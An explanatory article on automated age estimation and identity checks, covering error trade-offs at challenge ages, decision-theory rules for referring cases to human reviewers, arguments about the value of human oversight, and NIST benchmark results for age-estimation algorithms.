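# Human review in automated age verification and other high-stakes identity checks

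## How automated age and identity checks work, and where people step in

Automated age and identity checks are computer systems that decide, or help someone decide, how old a person is or who they are. A website may estimate a visitor's age from a selfie before it shows pornography. A benefits agency may ask applicants for a photograph of their driving licence and a short video of their face. A police force may compare a still from a shop camera with its custody photographs. In each case, software produces a number, and a cut-off that somebody has set determines the answer. Human review means that a person also looks at the case and has the power to change the answer.

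New laws have brought age checks into everyday use. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to confirm that users are at least 18, and Australia restricted social media for under-16s from 10 December 2025. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts age assurance (any method of establishing a person's age or age range) into verification, estimation, inference, and parental control and consent. Verification usually needs a document or a trusted record, while estimation can work from just a face.

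### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a picture of their face, without establishing who they are. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes three steps. First, a camera captures the face or the user uploads an image. Software then converts the image into a numerical representation. Finally, a model trained on faces of known age uses those numbers to estimate an age or age range. The estimate can be as specific as 36.4, an example given by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests these algorithms. Some algorithms return no age, only a score for a question such as whether the person is over 25.

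Age estimates can be off by years, so services commonly set a challenge age above the legal limit, often 25 where the limit is 18. Users estimated to be 25 or older get in, and everyone else must give further proof, including a 20-year-old whose age the software got exactly right. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) explain in *Age Assurance Online* that the software cannot reliably tell a user just above the limit from one just below it, so the service has to turn away everyone who is not clearly older.

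Websites often don't check ages themselves. In the typical arrangement that Rescorla and colleagues describe, the site sends the visitor to a separate company, an age verification provider, which collects the selfie or document, evaluates it and sends back a yes or a no. The site usually doesn't need to know what kind of evidence the provider used, so its moderators may have nothing to review. The provider may have nothing to review either, because age estimation can run without storing the photo, as Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. Deleting the photo protects the user's privacy, but a later reviewer will need new evidence.

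### Checking a document and the person who holds it

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies and the companies that serve them, divide an identity check into resolution (establishing which single person the applicant claims to be), validation (checking that the evidence is genuine and correct) and verification (checking that the evidence belongs to the applicant).

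In the document check, or validation step, software or a trained employee examines photographs of the card or passport for the right format, security features and signs of tampering. The software also compares the machine-readable strip or barcode with the printed text, and the identity service checks details such as the name and date of birth against the issuer's records or another credible source. Some digital documents carry a cryptographic signature, which software can verify without judging an image. For photographed documents, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allows up to one in ten false documents to pass and up to one in ten genuine documents to fail.

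Someone can present a genuine passport that belongs to another person. One-to-one verification checks for this by comparing the applicant's face with one reference image, usually the portrait on the document. The system calculates a similarity score and, if the score reaches the threshold, treats the two faces as the same person's. Phones that unlock by face and passport gates at airports work this way. Age estimation is a largely different technique. Developers train age estimators on photos labelled with ages and face matchers on pairs of photos labelled with identities, so good performance on one task is not evidence of good performance on the other.

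A person can make the same comparison by eye. NIST calls the trained employee who does this a "proofing agent". The agent can do it during a video call or afterwards, using a saved video and the uploaded document. A person may therefore have looked at the file even if the applicant completed the whole process alone.

None of these comparisons establishes that a real face was in front of the camera. An attacker can hold up a photo or wear a mask (a presentation attack), or bypass the camera and feed in a prepared video (an injection attack). Liveness checks test whether a live person is present, either by analysing the image passively or by asking the user to do something, such as turn their head. NIST requires that fewer than 7 in 100 presentation attacks by impostors succeed in testing. It regards liveness checks as only partial protection against injection, so identity services must also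 look for virtual cameras, tampered phones and traces of forgery in the media. A liveness check does not establish who the person is or how old they are, so a 16-year-old can pass one without any deception.

A human reviewer is not an independent safeguard against injected video if they see only the same forged feed as the software. NIST warns that forged video can defeat visual comparison by a proofing agent as well as automated matching, and it requires agents to learn the signs of forgery, such as lag, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone.

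### Searching a database

One-to-many search compares a face with every image in a database to suggest who the person may be. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the most common police version, which all forces in England and Wales use. Officers collect footage from a street camera, a phone or a doorbell and send an image of the unknown person to a trained operator. The software compares the image with custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones, called the candidate list. If the police have never photographed the person in custody, everyone on the list is someone else.

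In live facial recognition, a camera scans passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or courts. If two faces are similar enough, the system issues an alert. Some officers in Wales also use a phone app to identify people who cannot or will not give their name.

Identity services also search their databases to check whether a new applicant already has an account under another name. NIST allows at most one search in 1,000 to pick out the wrong person. It requires the test database to be at least 90% as large as the one the service uses or plans to use, because a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. A service that meets the limit could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 people in a million applications.

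### Errors, and what a threshold does to them

A false acceptance occurs when the software passes someone who should fail, such as a 16-year-old it estimates to be 26 or a man using his brother's passport. A false rejection is the reverse, as when a 30-year-old fails because the software estimates their age as 23. A false match occurs in searches, when the software puts forward the wrong person, such as a stranger who resembles the thief on the footage. Software can also fail to return any answer, and those cases need to be handled too.

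The term "false positive" can be confusing because its meaning depends on what the system is looking for. In age checks, a positive result means "old enough", so for regulators a false positive is a minor who passes. NIST reports a false positive rate for 16-year-olds, which is the share whom an algorithm estimates to be at or above the challenge age. On a police watchlist, a positive result means "wanted", so a false positive is an innocent passer-by whom the police wrongly stop.

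Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimation algorithms on photographs from US immigration offices and calculated both errors for an age limit of 18 at four challenge ages. The table gives their August 2025 results for one algorithm from the supplier Yoti. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers a newer round, from May 2026.

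| Challenge age | Minors aged 13–17 who pass | Adults aged 18–71 who must give more proof | Adults a perfect estimator would send for more proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

The figures for minors give younger ages less weight, while the figures for adults weight every year of age equally. The last column is calculated for a flawless estimator. At a challenge age of 25, it would still hold back everyone from 18 to 24, which is 7 of the 54 years of age in the calculation. Most of the inconvenience to adults comes from this safety margin and would remain even if the software improved. Yoti's algorithm holds back fewer adults than a flawless one only because it overestimates some young adults' ages, the same kind of mistake that lets minors in.

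Other tasks involve the same trade-off. For one-to-one verification, NIST allows at most one in 10,000 impostor comparisons to pass but up to one in 100 comparisons for true holders to fail, which in effect treats accepting an impostor as a much worse error. In live facial recognition, the police choose the threshold, and a lower one finds more wanted people but wrongly flags more of everyone else. Changing the threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other, while better algorithms and sharper images can reduce both.

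### Where a person can step in

Referral sends a case to a reviewer before any decision takes effect. NIST requires it when a one-to-many search suggests that an applicant already has an account. The identity service may not refuse enrolment until someone has manually confirmed that the match is real, because the search may have found the applicant's twin.

Confirmation happens after the software produces an answer and before anyone acts on it. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, an operator examines the candidate list and decides whether any face matches, then an investigating officer makes further checks. At a live deployment, an officer compares the two images before approaching anyone. The reviewer starts with the software's suggestion, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it.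 Comparing the same two photographs again also does not provide corroboration, which is evidence for the identification that does not depend on the facial recognition result.

An appeal reopens a decision that has already taken effect. NIST requires identity services to offer a complaint process that people can easily find and use. The services must also notify each newly enrolled person at a validated address, so that a victim of impersonation can object. In age checks, an adult who was turned away may appeal, but appeals won't reveal that the system let in a 16-year-old, who has no reason to complain.

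A reviewer can fill that gap by taking a sample of closed cases, including those that passed, and deciding them again. This works only if the evidence still exists and the reviewer can find out the truth. The second decision may come too late to help the people in the sample, but it can show whether the threshold or the earlier review needs to change.

A fallback is a second method for someone who fails the first, and it may not involve a human. Suppose a 22-year-old fails a selfie check with a challenge age of 25. She uploads her passport, software validates it and compares the portrait with her selfie, and she gets access. The same fallback would not help someone who has no passport or whose camera is too poor for either check. Rescorla and colleagues argue that any practical system needs alternative methods, because each kind of evidence either leads to too many mistakes or is unavailable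 to too many people.

An applicant who can't complete the usual process needs someone with the authority to depart from it. NIST calls this person a trusted referee, someone trained to make risk-based decisions when an applicant, for example, lacks the normal documents or has recently changed name. NIST recommends, but does not require, that services offer a referee to people who fail fraud checks in a fully automated process, so a promise that users can "try another way" is not evidence of human review.

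### What a mistake costs

An adult who wrongly loses an account, or cannot open one, can often try another method, which may take only a few minutes, so an online service can reasonably set a high challenge age. Being refused a benefit is more serious because the applicant may need the money now. The people NIST expects to need a referee include disabled people, homeless people and victims of identity theft, who may also find it hard to contest a refusal.

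In asylum cases, age errors in either direction can put children at risk. A child mistaken for an adult can lose safeguarding protections and be housed with adults, while mistaking an adult for a child can endanger the children who share the accommodation. Officials already make these mistakes without software. POST cites UK statistics showing that 17% of people initially judged to be adults by officials in the second half of 2025 were later found to be children. The Home Office plans to test facial age estimation in 2026 and may use it to advise officials from 2027. A wrongful arrest causes immediate harm, and an appeal cannot undo the time spent in a cell, so human review matters most before the arrest.

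Decision theory can be used to work out when a reviewer should help prevent such mistakes, given the error rates and the consequences of errors, but the rates have to be measured. Tests of algorithms measure the error rates of the software alone, and experiments measure those of reviewers, usually with less at stake than in real work. Laws and standards establish what an organisation must do, which may differ from what it does. Records from age checks in use give a closer view of practice, though they mostly capture errors that someone noticed. Wrongful-arrest cases can show in detail how a reviewer let a false match through, but not how often that happens, because nobody counts the false matches that reviewers rejected. Audits, inspections and staff surveys can examine ordinary reviews directly, but their findings depend on how complete the records are and how candid the staff are.

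## When sending a case to a person reduces errors

Reviewers take time and make mistakes, so sending them every doubtful case can do more harm than good. In decision theory, a case is worth sending to a reviewer when the expected harm from the software's best available answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected harm from the reviewer's errors.

The idea of referring some cases to a person comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave a weight to a correct reading, to each type of error and to a "rejection", in which the machine declines to identify the character. The aim was to find the design with the lowest average weight. Rejection in this sense corresponds to referring a case, not to refusing an applicant.

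### The referral rule

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a penalty of c. Under Chow's rule, the machine declines whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. If there are two possible answers and c is 0.2, it answers only when one of them has at least an 80% chance of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine which side of the cut-off a case falls on, so it doesn't have to distinguish an 88% chance from a 96% chance.

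In 1970 Chow worked out how errors fall as the machine declines more cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the gains shrink because the machine declines its most doubtful cases first. When the cut-off is near a 0.2 chance of error, declining another 100 cases avoids about 20 machine errors, compared with about 5 when the cut-off is near 0.05.

Identity checks complicate this rule because false acceptances and false rejections rarely do equal harm, and because the person who takes over the case can be wrong too. In the general form of the rule, given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the machine declines to decide when its expected loss from deciding is at least the loss from declining. The expected loss can weight the two kinds of error differently, and the reviewer's errors count toward the loss from declining.

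Let p be the probability that the person should fail the check. Passing them has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false acceptance. Failing them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false rejection. Without a reviewer, the service would choose whichever is smaller, so it should refer the case when:

min(p × cost of false acceptance, (1 − p) × cost of false rejection) > cost of review + expected cost of the reviewer's errors

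The reviewer can also make either mistake, so the last term is p × the reviewer's chance of passing someone who should fail × the cost of a false acceptance, plus (1 − p) × the reviewer's chance of failing someone who should pass × the cost of a false rejection.

An example with invented costs shows how much the last term matters. Suppose a false acceptance costs £1,000, a false rejection £50 and a review £2. If reviewers never made mistakes, the service should refer every applicant whose probability of being an impostor is between 0.2% and 96%. If reviewers instead pass 14% of impostors and reject 6% of genuine applicants, the range shrinks to between about 0.6% and 24%. Above 24%, the service should reject applicants without review, because reviewers would let too many impostors through.

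The rule can also show that no review is worthwhile. If a quick fallback, such as a passport upload, brings the cost of a false rejection down to £1, a £2 review always costs more than it saves.

All of this requires a trustworthy value of p, which identity software doesn't usually provide. A similarity score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces belong to the same person, because the true probability also depends on how many impostors apply. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact probabilities impossible to obtain in practice and describes a method that uses the scores directly. Developers examine the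 errors at every possible threshold and choose the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost. Cases that score between the two are referred to a person.

### Predicting the reviewer's errors

The last term is the hardest to estimate because the service has to predict how likely the reviewer is to get a case wrong before the reviewer sees it. Machine learning researchers call their approach to this problem "learning to defer".

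Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models that either decide a case or hand it to an outside decision-maker. The older approach penalizes the model by a fixed amount for each case it hands over. Madras and colleagues instead penalized it for the decision-maker's errors on those cases, so the model could learn where the decision-maker was weak. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

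Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. The older approach would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Likewise, if a reviewer treats one group unfairly and the model is less biased, the model should refer fewer cases from that group. In their experiments, learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even with biased or inconsistent decision-makers. However, the decision-makers were simulated because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate.

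Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally and review is free, the best possible rule is for the model to defer when its confidence in its best answer is no greater than the expert's chance of being right about that case. Their method adds a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and trains everything together on past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's decision. The same calculation can easily include a charge for each case sent to the expert.

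Training the model together with the rule for sending cases to the expert matters because a simple model can't be accurate on every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, where the expert is always right about the larger one. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither well, whereas joint training can fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

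An identity service would struggle to assemble the training data. It often never learns that it accepted an impostor, so it lacks the correct answer for that case. Its reviewers have also seen only the cases that the current threshold sent them, so the service has little evidence of how they would do on others. The service could insert test cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue, including cases it would normally decide automatically. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites 2025 work on the related problems of missing expert decisions and workload limits, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary.

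### An example with a million applicants

This example applies the rule to a whole caseload, using invented rates and costs. An identity service receives 1,000,000 applications, 1,000 of them from impostors. Its software flags 10,890 people: 900 impostors (90% of them) and 9,990 genuine applicants (1% of them). Only 8.3% of the flagged people are impostors, because genuine applicants outnumber impostors by 999 to 1.

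If the service refuses everyone it flags, it wrongly refuses 9,990 people and misses 100 impostors. Suppose reviewers check the flagged cases instead, and they pass 14% of the impostors and reject 6% of the genuine applicants. False rejections fall to about 599, but 226 impostors now get through. At five minutes a case, the reviews take about 908 hours, or nearly six months for one full-time employee.

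Total errors fall by more than 90%, but over twice as many impostors get in. This is unavoidable when reviewers see only flagged cases, because they cannot catch the 100 impostors the software passed, and every impostor they fail to recognise adds to that number. Whether the service should accept this trade-off depends on what each error costs. If a false acceptance costs £1,000, a false rejection £50 and a review £2, reviewers save £469,530 by preventing false rejections, lose £126,000 by admitting extra impostors and cost £21,780 in working time. The net gain over refusing everyone flagged is £321,750.

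The table changes only the share of flagged impostors that reviewers pass.

| Flagged impostors whom reviewers pass | All impostors who get through | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | £402,750 |
| 14% | 226 | £321,750 |
| 30% | 370 | £177,750 |
| 50% | 550 | −£2,250 |
| 60% | 640 | −£92,250 |

Review stops saving money when reviewers pass about half of the impostors they see. That limit is lenient, but it tightens quickly as the cost of fraud rises. If each false acceptance costs £5,000, reviewers can pass no more than about 10% of flagged impostors before review loses money, and the original reviewers, at 14%, would exceed that limit. If a false acceptance costs less than about £67, the service would do better to ignore the flags and let everyone in.

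Whether human review helps also depends on the number of impostors. Suppose a fraud ring attacks the service and 10,000 of the million applicants are impostors. Nearly half of the flagged people are now impostors, well above the 24% limit in the earlier calculation. If each false acceptance again costs £1,000, reviewers who are as accurate as before let in 1,260 flagged impostors and leave the service £832,500 worse off than if it had refused everyone flagged. A review policy that works in an ordinary month may therefore need to be suspended during an attack.

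If the reviewers also checked the other 989,110 applicants at the same error rates, they would find 86 of the 100 impostors the software missed in the original example. They would also refuse about 59,000 genuine applicants and spend about 82,000 hours on the checks. The real result would probably be worse, because the impostors who got past the software may be the most convincing ones.

If all errors were equally bad and review were free, the case for reviewers would be much weaker. The best automatic policy would be to pass everyone flagged, which is right 91.7% of the time, while the reviewers are right 93.3% of the time. Referral would still be better under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, but only just. Most of the benefit in the example comes from the particular weights it gives the two kinds of error, so an organisation that hasn't decided how bad each error is can't tell whether its reviewers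 are worth having.

### What makes a reviewer useful

Sending a case to a person reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the referred cases. Accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to this, because the referred cases are the ones with blurred photographs, damaged documents or strangers who look alike.

A reviewer might do better than the software because the reviewer has information the software lacks. They might call the authority that issued the document, ask the applicant about a recent name change, or notice that the account has a ten-year history. Giving reviewers another source of information can often improve reviews more than asking them to look harder.

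The reviewer also needs to make different mistakes from the software. Suppose a face matcher wrongly matches 100 pairs of strangers, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of randomly chosen pairs of strangers. The reviewer might accept 30 or 50 of the false matches, because the software has picked out people who resemble each other, and resemblance fools people too. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the reviewer would accept only about five. Multiplying the two error rates together assumes that they are unrelated, so it would make the combined system look much safer than it is.

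Even a capable reviewer needs enough time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says overseers work to tight schedules with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Rushing them may save little. In the example, cutting each review from five minutes to one would save about £17,400, but that saving would disappear if rushing led reviewers to pass 16% of flagged impostors instead of 14%.

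Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software and must be willing to use it. If managers question every disagreement with the software but never an agreement, the safest choice for the reviewer is to agree. Automation bias can also lead reviewers to agree with the software, even without pressure from managers.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, review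 that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is not an adequate safeguard.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A person who loses a benefit or faces arrest may want someone to hear their side, whether or not hearings make decisions more accurate on average. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, list nine roles for a person in an automated decision, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person can also give reasons, show respect for the individual, take responsibility, keep things running when the software breaks, or slow the process down. Some of the roles are less admirable, such as being there to show that regulators have done something.

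In the stronger version of the argument for a hearing, a machine's decision treats a person as an object, and a human decision-maker is inherently more respectful. In the weaker version, the human matters because they can, for example, listen to an explanation and change the result. The weaker version is more convincing, because it is hard to see how a reviewer who never reads the applicant's explanation shows them any respect. Instead of reviewing every flagged case, the service can offer a hearing to those who ask, as long as it doesn't impose any serious harm on them beforehand.

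Human review also doesn't guarantee that applicants get a real explanation. A reviewer who compares two photographs can give a reason the applicant can answer, such as a difference in the ears, but one who confirms a score without knowing what produced it can only invent an explanation afterwards. Review may still make the decision seem more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision mattered far more. An organisation that wants people to accept its decisions may therefore gain more from collecting evidence for each decision than from having a person sign off.

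Unforeseen cases are a stronger reason to have a person available. The referral rule depends on p being roughly right, but software can give a wrong answer with high confidence when someone is unlike the people in its training data, such as an applicant whose face has changed after surgery. No threshold will reliably send that case to a reviewer, so the applicant needs a way to reach one directly. This is still meant to reduce errors, but such cases are so rare that a test of average accuracy would hardly show the benefit.

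Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it. Both the agency and the supplier avoid fixing the underlying problem.

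The first part of this argument is an empirical claim that can be false for a particular system. If tests show that reviewers cut wrongful refusals from 9,990 to 599 without letting in too many impostors, review is useful. The second part can still hold, because it depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. The software works better with reviewers than without them, but if the agency would never have bought it without the promise of review, the fair comparison is with the process it replaced, which may have wrongly refused only 200 people. Evaluations that compare the software with and without reviewers miss any increase in wrongful refusals over the old process.

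Green recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the system. He doesn't recommend simply removing the reviewers. His proposal would also protect the purposes of review other than accuracy, such as giving people a hearing, since a hearing before someone who cannot change the outcome also gives false reassurance.

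Accountability looks like the weakest reason for sending a case to a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so shields the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. They had no direct reading of the water level, and the tank they relied on gave misleading information. Early press coverage still focused on human error. A reviewer who has two minutes, a poor photograph and a high match score could be blamed in the same way after a wrongful arrest.

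Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident but objects to ending the inquiry there, so her argument doesn't excuse every careless reviewer. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. If they don't, responsibility should extend to those who chose the threshold, designed the screen and set the workload. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes changing the law along these lines, to move liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

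Crootof and colleagues also warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person because people handle context better than software does, but the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. When the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and kept installing a modified version of the same navigation system.

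Crootof and colleagues ask regulators to state the human reviewer's purpose and then regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and staffing, with that purpose in mind. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision. The reviewer's purpose also determines how to test the review. A service that wants reviewers to catch impostors should measure how many they catch. If it wants to give applicants a hearing, it should check whether applicants can present new facts and how often those facts change the decision.

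## Tests of facial age estimation

The referral rule depends on how often the software is wrong about the people it will check. The largest independent source of error rates for facial age estimation is NIST's evaluation, which has tested dozens of algorithms on about 11 million photographs.

### How NIST runs its evaluation

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they have never seen. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes the tests as "black box", meaning that NIST looks only at the software's answers, not at how it reaches them. According to NIST, entry is free and open to developers worldwide. Each developer can submit a new version every four months, so the results change several times a year.

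The photographs come from four government sources: visa applications at consulates in Mexico, arrest mugshots in the United States, portraits from immigration offices, and webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. Mugshots and immigration portraits follow a standard set-up. The webcam pictures have lower contrast and more often show people looking away from the camera. Most websites would receive phone selfies, which none of the four sources provides. Hanaoka and colleagues also exclude live sessions, in which a person could retake a bad picture, and they don't test disguises or cosmetics.

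The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimated and true age. If software estimates a 17-year-old as 20, a 30-year-old as 28 and a 40-year-old as 41, the gaps are 3, 2 and 1 years and the mean absolute error is 2 years. The mean error counts underestimates as negative, so here it is +0.67 years, a slight tendency to guess too old. NIST publishes both, along with how often software fails to return an estimate and the false positive rate (the share of underage people who pass) at several challenge ages.

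Hanaoka and colleagues state that mean absolute error is not a suitable measure for age verification because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. Developers and news reports still tend to cite it first, and by that measure the technology has improved a great deal. The lowest average error by any algorithm on visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024 and 2.3 years by November 2026.

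### Why the rankings keep changing

NIST's latest round of tests is dated 6 November 2026. The table draws on *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, an analysis of up to 61 algorithms by the trade news site Biometric Update.

| What the test measures | Leading developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all ages, visa photos | ROC | 2.3 years |
| Mean absolute error, ages 13–17, visa photos | Innovatrics | 1.45 years |
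| Mean absolute error, ages 65 and over, visa photos | Onfido | 3.0 years |
| Mean absolute error across image resolutions, mugshots of white men aged 18–30 | Yoti | 1.7 years |
| Under-18s who pass at a challenge age of 25, border photos | Intellicheck | 0.2% of males, 0.3% of females |

A different algorithm leads in each of the five tests. Some of the gaps are tiny, and Idemia's algorithm is only 0.02 years behind Innovatrics's on teenagers. Others are large enough that a site for teenagers and a pharmacy with mostly older customers would have good reason to choose different suppliers.

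Even the overall average depends on whether each photograph or each year of age counts equally. Weighting photographs equally gives common ages more influence. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that this choice alone can change the ranking of the algorithms.

Judging algorithms by their errors at the age threshold changes the ranking again. In February, ROC's previous algorithm had the lowest mean absolute error of any entry for South Asian women and for West Africans of both sexes, yet it came 25th for false positives at ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Results from the August round may explain why. Algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, and Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* names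 this ROC algorithm and one of Yoti's as accurate overall but markedly prone to overestimating teenagers' ages. A three-year error lets a 17-year-old buy alcohol only if it is an overestimate.

A buyer could instead look for algorithms that stay below a fixed error rate in all conditions. Biometric Update applied a 1% limit across both sexes, every type of photograph, and two common settings (a legal age of 18 with a challenge age of 25, and 21 with 28). Only one of the 61 algorithms, from Idemia, met the limit, with a worst result of 0.8%. Five stayed under 1.5%. This seems a better way to choose than any single ranking, because a service rarely controls who its users are or what cameras they own.

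### Average error and errors at a limit

An algorithm can become more accurate on average but worse at enforcing an age limit. Paravision's November entry cut its average error for women in the US setting from 4.0 to 2.2 years. But in the UK setting, the share of under-18 females it let through rose from 0.6% to 1.0%.

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem on a larger scale in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The researchers built a model to detect people who give a false age when they enrol or update their details. They tested it on 283,515 photographs of about 192,000 people, none of whom appeared in the training data, and found a mean absolute error of 2.94 years. Five of the seven authors work for the authority that runs Aadhaar, so these are the operator's own figures.

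Three ages matter in Aadhaar. Children under 5 enrol without fingerprints or iris scans, people gain various rights at 18, and some pensions start at 60. The table shows the results when the researchers used each age as an exact cut-off. At 5, a false acceptance means the model estimated that an older child was under 5. At 18 and 60, it means the model estimated that a younger person had reached the cut-off.

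| Age limit | Mean absolute error near the limit | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 years | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 18 | 2.07 years | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 3.76 years | 2.6% | 21.4% |

More than one in five people aged 60 or over would fail the check at 60. Faces change slowly in later life, which makes ages harder to tell apart, and the model also underestimates this group's ages by 2.2 years on average. Readers could not have predicted this from the 2.94-year figure alone. The 5.7% at 18 is a share of everyone under 18, including toddlers, who are easy to distinguish from adults, so the rate for 17-year-olds alone must be much higher.

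The false rejection rate falls sharply, to 3.6%, with a margin of six years around 60. The model then accepts only people it estimates to be 66 or over, rejects only those it estimates to be under 54, and leaves the rest to a document check. This is the two-threshold rule recommended in decision theory.

Athar and colleagues intend the model only to flag cases for an operator to review while enrolment continues. The workload depends on how large a gap between declared and estimated age triggers a review. A 10-year gap would flag 1.5% of the test photographs, and a 5-year gap would flag 19.5%. At those rates, Aadhaar's 22.4 million new enrolments in 2024–25 would lead to very roughly 330,000 or 4.4 million reviews, not counting any of the 283 million updates. The real numbers would differ because the test set is deliberately balanced across age groups.

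The data also have a weakness that no margin can fix. The study treats the ages people declared when they enrolled as their true ages, but these are the records the model is meant to check. If a 57-year-old has successfully claimed to be 60 and the model estimates 57, the study counts the model as wrong.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how far an average error can mislead. Suppose an algorithm has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, has no tendency to guess too old or too young, and makes errors that follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), which is about 1.25:

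standard deviation = 2.5 × 1.25 ≈ 3.13 years

Someone who has just turned 17 passes a cut-off of 18 if the software overestimates their age by at least one year, or 0.32 standard deviations. The chance of that is 37%. For the same person to pass a challenge age of 25, the software must overestimate by at least eight years, or 2.55 standard deviations, and the chance falls to 0.5%. The table gives the results for other exact ages.

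| True age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 74% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |

The challenge age works, but many adults would have to give further proof of age, including about 94% of 20-year-olds and half of those who have just turned 25.

If the service keeps the cut-off at 18, halving the software's mean absolute error from 2.5 to 1.25 years would still let 26% of 17-year-olds through. A small bias has a large effect at a high challenge age. If the software guesses everyone one year too old, its mean absolute error rises only from 2.5 to 2.6 years, but the share of 17-year-olds who pass a challenge age of 25 rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

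Real algorithms also make more large errors than a bell curve predicts. In NIST's August 2025 results, an algorithm from Regula had a mean absolute error of 2.2 years for 18-to-24-year-olds in immigration portraits. If its errors were unbiased and normally distributed, about 0.3% of people aged 17 and a half would pass a cut-off of 25. Hanaoka and colleagues found that 2.4% of 17-year-olds passed, one of the best results in the table. The calculation helps show how the cut-off, average error and bias interact, but a service should use measured error rates rather than this calculation to set a threshold.

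### Where the estimates go wrong

Algorithms make the most mistakes with people close to the age limit. Regula's algorithm passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, but 1.2% of 16-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. A tester can therefore make any algorithm look better by including more 14-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend testing with the mix of ages that the service actually gets.

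A human reviewer who looks at the same selfie may not estimate age more accurately than the software, because people misjudge ages too. For someone near the age limit, a passport is better evidence than a reviewer's estimate.

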